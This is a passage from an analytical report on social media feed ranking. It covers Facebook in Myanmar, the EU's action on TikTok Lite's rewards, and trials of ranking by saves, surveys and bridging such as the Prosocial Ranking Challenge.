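No one has published a measurement of how many people saw anti-Rohingya posts in 2017 because of ranking and how many would have seen them anyway. The second group could be large. The Jakarta Post (2018) reported that almost 12 million people were following the military-linked and other accounts and pages that Facebook removed in August 2018. A purely chronological feed would have shown those followers the same posts. Rio also found that the military and Buddhist nationalist groups used clickbait headlines and asked people to like and share their posts, which suggests they thought engagement would increase their reach.

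The link from posts to violence also varies. In Mandalay, a rumour on Facebook brought a mob into the street. The army's 2017 campaign was an organised operation, and posts are more likely to have built public support for it than to have caused soldiers to act. Ranking probably spread hatred further than hosting alone would have, but nobody has established how much further, or what share of the violence would have happened without ranking. Facebook might still find part of the answer in its records from 2017, if it has kept them.

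### What Facebook changed

Facebook's first measures were the stickers and a Burmese translation of its rules, which it launched in September 2015. Most of its other measures came in 2018, after the Rohingya had fled. In April, Zuckerberg promised American senators that the company would hire dozens more Burmese speakers. In August, Stecklow reported that Reuters had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. The next day Facebook said it had been "too slow", according to NDTV. Within hours of the UN mission's report later that month, the company removed 18 Facebook accounts and 52 pages. Those it banned included the army's commander, Min Aung Hlaing.

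By November Facebook had broadened its rules to cover misinformation that could contribute to imminent violence, and had stopped offering Zawgyi as a language option to new users. Its software had also begun to reduce the reach of posts with graphic violence and of dehumanising comments while staff reviewed them. Warofka said the company planned to do the same for posts from people and pages that published sensational material. These measures could limit how far a post spread before staff reviewed it, but Facebook kept its engagement-based ranking.

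Warofka also reported that Facebook had acted on about 64,000 pieces of hate speech in Myanmar in the third quarter of 2018, and had found 63 per cent of them before anyone reported them. This was an improvement on 13 per cent, but the 63 per cent figure excludes any hate speech that Facebook missed. If users had posted a million pieces of hate speech that quarter, Facebook would have acted on only 6.4 per cent of them and could still have reported 63 per cent. An internal document from 2019 estimated that the company acted on about 2 per cent of hate speech across the platform.

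In March 2022, the campaign group Global Witness tested Facebook's ad review by submitting eight Burmese-language advertisements containing hate speech against the Rohingya taken from the UN mission's reports, and Facebook approved all eight.

The changes came almost six years after the first warning on Amnesty's list, and they couldn't undo the harm. Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh asked the company to pay for a $1 million education project in their camps, but Amnesty reports that the company refused.

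### TikTok Lite

In April 2024 TikTok launched a version of its app called TikTok Lite in France and Spain. Users could earn points for tasks such as watching videos, then exchange them for Amazon vouchers, gift cards via PayPal or coins for tipping creators. The app's ranking already favoured videos that kept people watching, and the points gave users another reason to keep watching.

The DSA already required TikTok to assess risky new features before launch, and TikTok should have sent its assessment to the European Commission but hadn't. Within days, the Commission had made its requests and TikTok had responded, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* and European Interest describe.

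| Date in 2024 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 April | The Commission asks for the risk assessment within 24 hours and for other information by 26 April |
| 18 April | The deadline passes without the assessment |
| 22 April | The Commission opens formal proceedings, demands the assessment by 23 April and says it intends to suspend the rewards |
| 24 April | TikTok suspends the rewards programme in the EU |
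| 5 August | TikTok's commitment to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU becomes binding |

The 24-hour deadline was less harsh than it sounds, because TikTok should already have had the document and only needed to send it. EUbusiness' *Brussels threatens to suspend TikTok reward programme in EU* (2024) notes that these were the Commission's second proceedings against TikTok under the DSA. The first, begun in February, already covered the suspected addictive design of the main app.

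The Commission suspected that the rewards could encourage addictive behaviour, especially in children, but the programme ended before anyone could find out whether they did. The Commission could act without showing harm because the missing risk assessment was itself a suspected breach, and that was enough to stop the programme within a week. Safety staff inside a company may have to prove that a launch will do harm, whereas the duty to assess risk before launch required TikTok to show that it had examined the risk.

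The duty to assess risks first didn't prevent the launch of TikTok Lite, and people in two countries were already collecting points when the Commission intervened. A company could also meet a deadline with a thin assessment, and regulators would need much longer to dispute its quality than to notice that it was missing. Even honest assessors can only report the risks they foresee. Facebook expected its 2018 ranking change to improve people's well-being, and assessors that year might well have agreed.

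TikTok could also give up the rewards easily because the programme was new, separate from the rest of the app and available in only two EU countries. None of this is true of the main feed. Engineers adjust it through small experiments, too many for a regulator to read an assessment of each one. Few of these would count as a critical new feature, even if together they make it much harder to stop scrolling.

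For the main feed, the Commission therefore has to rely on the general duty to assess and reduce risks, and to build a case about a product that people already use. It secured a binding commitment on the rewards 105 days after opening proceedings. TikTok could no longer pay Europeans to watch its videos, but it could still use their viewing time to decide what to show them next. The Commission had opened its case on TikTok's addictive design two months before the rewards case, and by November 2026, after 33 months, it had produced only preliminary findings.

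## Ranking by signals other than engagement: Pinterest and other trials

In most of the cases so far, companies ranked by engagement first and dealt with the harm later. A few companies and research groups have chosen a different criterion in advance, and their results give some idea of how far companies can do this under commercial pressure.

### Pinterest and the save button

Pinterest is an advertising-funded site where people save pictures of recipes, clothes, rooms and other ideas they may want to use. In *A more positive internet?* (2023), the company said it prioritises what it calls "inspired actions", such as saves, instead of ranking by views alone. Bill Ready, its chief executive, explained why in an interview for *The decision that tanked Pinterest's stock* (Marioni, 2025). He said drivers slow down to look at a car crash, but most would say no if offered the chance to see another.

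A save still counts as engagement by the usual definition, because it is a user action that the company records. Facebook also shifted its ranking from passive viewing to deliberate actions in 2018, and ended up rewarding arguments. Ranking by saves probably carries less risk of this, since people often comment on a post they hate but seldom save it.

Pinterest uses some signals other than engagement. If users specify a body type, hair pattern or skin tone, it can favour matching pictures, according to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*. It also asks users whether they find its content inspiring and relevant. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Bringing Better Feeds to Life* reports that Pinterest uses the answers to judge new ranking models before launching them.

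Pinterest has published much less about the results. Its 2023 account includes no A/B test of saves against views and no retention figures. It does cite a study with the Greater Good Science Center at the University of California, Berkeley, in which ten minutes a day of inspiring content on Pinterest helped protect young people against burnout and stress. But Pinterest adds that inspiring content from anywhere could help, so the study provides evidence about the content but little about the ranking.

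Ready points to the company's growth. By June 2025 Pinterest had more than 570 million users, over 40 per cent of them from Generation Z, and its share price was 86 per cent higher than when he took over three years earlier. Neither figure isolates the effect of ranking. Marioni attributes a 26 per cent fall in the share price in spring 2023 to putting well-being first, but links it to Pinterest's decision to make under-16s' accounts private, which is separate from ranking. Investors also react to other things. After one set of third-quarter results the shares fell by about 20 per cent, although revenue had grown by 17 per cent, Fielding reports in *Pinterest CEO*.

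Pinterest researchers Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025) treat visits to previously saved content as a key indicator of retention, but write that it is often unclear which recommendation or action brought someone back. Pinterest is good evidence that a company funded by advertising can favour deliberate actions and keep growing, but nobody outside the company can tell whether it grew because of this choice, or how much engagement it gave up.

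### Losing engagement first and gaining users later

Cunningham and colleagues, two of whom worked at Pinterest, collected better evidence from several companies. They drafted 20 propositions about ranking, which 18 people then spent eight hours discussing and revising. The participants came from seven large platforms, three universities and a research institute, and included former staff of an eighth platform.

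The participants agreed that engagement ranking works commercially. Twitter had kept some users on a chronological feed since 2016, and by 2022 they were seeing about 38 per cent fewer posts a day than other users. The participants also thought that deliberate actions, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, were more valuable for retention than quick ones, which supports Pinterest's choice.

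Their strongest case for going beyond engagement is for using quality scores, which paid raters or classifiers give to an item regardless of who is looking at it. Many participants found that items with high predicted engagement tended to have low quality scores. A platform that favours quality will therefore usually lose some engagement at first, but two experiments suggest that it can gain engagement later.

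YouTube reported that demoting tabloid material eventually increased watch time, although watch time was down by 0.5 per cent after three weeks. Facebook ran the opposite experiment, removing some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were seeing about 0.4 per cent more posts, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

The evidence has limits. The YouTube result comes from a company executive, and the Facebook result comes from leaked documents and a journalist's book. The Facebook terms that mattered most dealt with clickbait and pages stuffed with advertisements, which annoy the people who see them. As with excessive notifications, a company has its own reasons to remove these once it has measured the loss. A company trying to retain users has less reason to demote content that they enjoy but that harms other people.

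Companies also cannot easily optimise rankings for well-being itself. Ranking changes usually moved broad outcomes such as well-being or polarisation by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its 2018 change and found no difference in general well-being, although Zuckerberg had justified the change partly as a way to improve it. One platform reported more success with narrow aims, such as reducing unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers.

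### How a survey answer becomes part of a score

Cunningham and colleagues thought surveys about individual items were among the most promising signals, and five of the seven platforms said they already used them. *Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta, describes building such a signal for a video feed.

The app first asked a sample of users how likely they were to return to the platform for "more posts like this". The question appeared at random moments, including after videos people had skipped, and received 63,708 answers in 18 countries. Some people answer surveys more readily than others, so the researchers weighted the answers to match the wider user base on traits such as age, region and activity.

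They then trained a model to predict the probability *p* that any given user would answer positively about any given video. Its inputs include the system's existing engagement predictions, the user's past behaviour and information about the video. Finally, they adjusted the ranking score:

- if p is above 0.76, new score = old score + α
- if p is below 0.38, new score = old score − β × (0.38 − p)
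- otherwise, the score stays the same

Engineers choose α and β. In this invented example, α is 0.05 and β is 0.5.

| Video | Old score | p | New score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street fight | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.60 − 0.09 = 0.51 |
| Pop star's new haircut | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Mending a puncture | 0.55 | 0.80 | 0.55 + 0.05 = 0.60 |

The street fight drops from first place to last, and the puncture video rises to the top.

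In a real 14-day test, the adjustment cut "not interested" feedback by 2.6 per cent and reports of bad content by 1.36 per cent. Sessions per user rose by 0.03 per cent, with a margin of error nearly as large. On a service with a billion sessions a day, that tiny gain would mean 300,000 more a day.

The researchers also asked people whether a video had been worth their time. Adding those answers to a model that predicted whether someone would return the next day left its accuracy at 78 per cent, whereas adding their answers about whether they would return raised it to 83 per cent. A company that selects questions by how well they predict retention would therefore drop "Was this worth your time?" and keep "Will you come back?" But someone who can't stop scrolling could truthfully answer that she is very likely to come back, so a survey can end up measuring what the company wants instead of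 what the user wants.

Even when a survey question is good, predictions of people's answers are rough. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so the predictions account for about 4 per cent of the variation. Weighting responses by age and region can't correct for traits the company doesn't record, such as patience with surveys.

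The wording of a question also changes the answers. Platforms have often found that people answer quite differently when asked whether a post angers them than when asked whether it angers other people. Staff can even look for a question whose answers support something they already want to do. Former Facebook employees have claimed that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

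Surveys of randomly chosen users are harder for creators to rig than likes. But the ranking mostly uses predicted survey answers, which the model bases partly on behaviour, so if long comments predict favourable answers, creators will ask for them.

Surveys can improve a feed despite these faults. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook began ranking political posts partly by whether it predicted users would call them "worth your time", and views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent. The evidence on retention is thinner. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention, but Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence.

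### Approval from people who usually disagree

A system can also look for items that people on opposing sides both value. Researchers call this bridging-based ranking. A simple version scores each post by its approval in whichever group likes it less. Suppose a town has equal numbers of left- and right-wing users, who approve of four posts as follows:

| Post | Left | Right | Average | Lower of the two |
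|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued dog | 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Attack on the mayor | 90% | 10% | 50% | 10% |
| Guide to the council's budget | 45% | 40% | 42.5% | 40% |
| Damp housing on one estate | 60% | 15% | 37.5% | 15% |

Ranking by average approval puts the attack on the mayor second, while ranking by the lower of the two groups' approval figures puts it last and moves the budget guide up to second. A larger group can't outvote a smaller one under this rule, because both have to approve.

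The example also shows some weaknesses of bridging. The dog post ranks first under either rule, so a bridging feed may fill with pleasant posts unrelated to any dispute. The housing report may be true and urgent, but it ranks low because most right-wing users in this town don't care about the estate. Both sides can also approve of something false. And the designers must decide which division counts, since a post that appeals to both left and right may still divide users by age.

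The best-known use is Community Notes on X, which chooses which user-written notes to show to correct or explain posts. Twitter's researchers found in 2022 that notes approved by a more diverse group scored higher for helpfulness and correcting false information. Facebook found in 2020 that comments tended to be better when they drew engagement from a politically diverse audience.

Whole feeds ranked this way are much rarer. The Knight-Georgetown Institute names Sparkable, a small non-profit platform that favours posts rated highly by people who have disagreed before. The institute also describes a feed announced in 2023 by the video site Dailymotion, which adds videos with different opinions on subjects a user already enjoys. But showing different opinions isn't enough to make a feed bridging, because viewers may dislike them.

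### Five rankings tested on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, a preprint from March 2026, reports an unusually large test of such ideas. The challenge's organisers invited researchers to submit ranking algorithms, which academic judges assessed. The organisers tested three of the submissions and two simpler designs of their own on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025.

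Volunteers installed a browser extension that sent the top posts in their feeds to the researchers' server, then displayed the altered feed. The control group's posts also went through the server, with the same delay, but stayed in their original order. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024) explains that outside researchers have increasingly limited access to the full pool of posts a platform considers for each user. Three of the five rankers partly compensated for this by adding posts from elsewhere.

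| Ranker | What it did | Effect on affective polarisation, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank bridging | Moved up posts and comments with traits such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank bridging, downrank toxic | Also moved down insults and moral outrage | −0.042 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which, say, a liberal took a typically conservative view | Not significant |
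| Diverse approval | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that both parties' supporters would probably value | Not significant |
| Add news | Added posts from 95 credible sources with varied politics | −0.044 |

The pooled effect was equivalent to reversing about two and a half years of the rise in American affective polarisation. Participants grew warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. They also came to trust people in general slightly more. Their well-being, support for political violence and knowledge of the news did not measurably change, even among those who received extra news.

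These alternatives had some drawbacks for both platforms and users. On average, participants spent 22 seconds a day less on Facebook and 12 seconds less on Reddit, but 19 seconds more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences overall, mainly in the groups that received extra news or posts that challenged stereotypes. The combination that promoted bridging posts and demoted toxic ones did not significantly worsen reported experiences.

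Stray and colleagues conclude that the economic trade-offs don't rule out healthier rankings. The X result supports this conclusion, because it suggests that a company may not have found the ranking that keeps people longest. The Facebook result is less encouraging than it looks. If participants spent half an hour a day there, losing 22 seconds would cut that by about 1.2 per cent. Facebook would certainly notice a change of that size, since Meta's researchers counted a 0.03 per cent rise in sessions as an improvement.

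We learn less from the experiment about bridging by approval. The "diverse approval" ranker used a language model's estimates of what average Democrats and Republicans would think of the posts, rather than ratings from real party members, and the team had not systematically checked those estimates. The other rankers had similar problems. The researchers dropped a classifier for "nuance" after discovering that it mostly detected long comments.

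The sample also shrank, from 17,095 people who installed the extension to 9,386 who kept it for at least a week and 3,739 who completed the final survey. The researchers found no sign that people dropped out of some groups more than others, but those who stayed may differ from ordinary users. The extension worked only on computers, although most people use social media on their phones. That could have weakened the effects, and the time figures leave out most social media use. Still, the effect on feelings towards the parties, a 1.5-point narrowing of the gap on a 100-point scale, is close to what Piccardi and colleagues found on X, which makes it easier to believe.

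A smaller trial tested similar classifiers on comments below news articles. *Re-Ranking News Comments by Constructiveness and Curiosity* (2024) reports that reordering the comments made them seem more respectful, trustworthy and interesting, though such impressions are easier to change than readers' feelings about a political party.

### Controls that few people use

Letting people choose is the most direct way to learn what they want, but most platforms at the 2024 workshop said that only a few per cent of users used any ranking control beyond following accounts. Research on Twitter in 2022 found that between 1 and 10 per cent of users had opted out of the ranked feed. Meta found that 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to switch the setting on, whereas 35 per cent left them hidden when that was the default.

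Low use of controls doesn't prove that people are content. Some young users told Meta that changing their notification settings was "overwhelming". One platform increased participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. Even rarely used controls can improve a feed for everyone. In 2022 Facebook trained a model on presses of the small X in the corner of a post and used its predictions in ranking, which reduced viral inflammatory content by 8 to 10 per cent.

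Newer tools give users more control. On Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds, people can use Graze Social or SkyFeed to design their own ranking and share it. Flipboard has been testing Surf, which combines sources from several networks. There is little public data on how many people use these tools, and the tools suit people who already care about ranking. Workshop participants hoped that users might one day tell an AI assistant what they wanted to see, but pointed out that people who won't press a button to adjust their feed may not write a request either.

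The optional feed without personalisation that Meta promised teenagers in 2026 faces the same obstacle.

### The Georgetown proposals

If users rarely change their settings, a company's defaults and the targets it sets for its staff matter more. *Better Feeds* (Moehring, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules for both. It was written by academics, campaigners and former platform staff brought together by the Knight-Georgetown Institute. They think misaligned incentives, more than technology, are the main obstacle to better ranking.

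Platforms would have to publish their ranking weights, their measures of long-term user value and the metrics they use to judge product teams. The last requirement is unusual and sensible, because a team that earns bonuses for raising time spent will look for ways to do so, whatever weights the company has published. Users would get a choice of recommender systems, including one designed for their long-term value. Minors would get that system by default, or an unpersonalised feed if the platform knew too little about what served them. The group would make the long-term system the default for all users outside the United States.

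Platforms would also have to run holdout experiments continuously, each lasting at least 12 months, publish the overall results and let an independent auditor check them. This would be a big change, because the Knight-Georgetown Institute found that most platforms run no holdout longer than a business quarter. Small companies would find it hard because they have fewer users to put in a holdout group.

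A year may not always be enough. Facebook's test of its quality terms gave opposite results after a month and after two years, and outsiders don't know when the result reversed. A holdout also won't show whether users feel regret unless the company asks them. The rule would need exceptions for urgent safety fixes too. Otherwise it could require companies to withhold safeguards from some users, as TikTok did when it kept one from 15 million Americans and was condemned by senators.

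In 2024 Minnesota passed an act similar to parts of the plan. It requires platforms to disclose how they weigh quality and stated preferences against engagement, and to report experiments on more than 1,000 users. But American courts may not allow compulsory disclosure. A federal appeals court found that a California law probably violated the First Amendment by making platforms reveal their moderation policies on subjects such as hate speech.

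### Letting users decide together

Disclosure would tell people which values a company had chosen without giving them any part in the choice. In 2020, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell proposed giving users a say by involving them in design and asking for their judgement in retrospect. The Knight-Georgetown Institute suggests a related method in which a small group of users studies the question in depth and the platform applies the group's conclusions to everyone.

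A platform might invite 300 randomly chosen users to spend several weekends examining their past recommendations, hearing from engineers and critics, and deciding what the recommender should optimise for. They could conclude, for example, that the platform should accept 2 per cent less viewing time in return for 10 per cent less regret. Engineers can use a figure like that when deciding whether to launch a change. They can't get it from a survey of passing reactions, because nobody considers such trade-offs in the moment between one video and the next.

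So far, companies and researchers have tried only parts of this. Community Notes lets volunteers judge corrections together but doesn't change the main feed, and Bluesky's tools let individuals design their own feeds. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, academics chose the rankers, and users consented to the experiment but didn't vote on its aims. One problem with a full trial is that, after several weekends of discussion, the 300 would know far more than other users and might no longer want the same things.

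### Why sceptics expect little to change

Sceptics can accept most of these results and still doubt that companies will act on them much. According to *Ranking by engagement* (2023), platform leaders care most about long-run retention and would give up much engagement for it. If so, a company will use a quality score or a survey only as long as it keeps users. The company experiments fit this account. YouTube, Facebook and Meta's video feed all ended with more use or more sessions when they ranked by something besides immediate engagement, so none of them shows a company accepting a lasting loss for its users' sake.

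Companies can't test every change that might pay, so outside trials may find improvements that a company would be happy to keep. But that doesn't help with changes that make people better off and still leave the company with fewer users after two years. The Knight-Georgetown Institute sees more promise in businesses that don't depend on selling views and clicks, such as the dating app Hinge, which asks people after a date how it went. Hinge has an obvious goal that its customers share, whereas people use a general social feed for news, gossip, company and distraction, often in the same short visit.

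These aims conflict, so somebody has to choose between them. The ranker that added news reduced polarisation but made people's experience worse. The one that challenged stereotypes added only posts that had passed several filters, including limits on pessimism and on strong partisanship on either side. Members of the research team set the thresholds by labelling posts themselves. Their choices may be reasonable, but a campaigner with bad news to report could fairly ask who gave them the authority to make them. Engagement ranking involves such choices too, though they are easier to overlook.

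A law that applied to every platform, as the proposed KIDS Act would for children in the EU, could keep an unprofitable ranking criterion in use, but legislators would then have to make some of these choices themselves.
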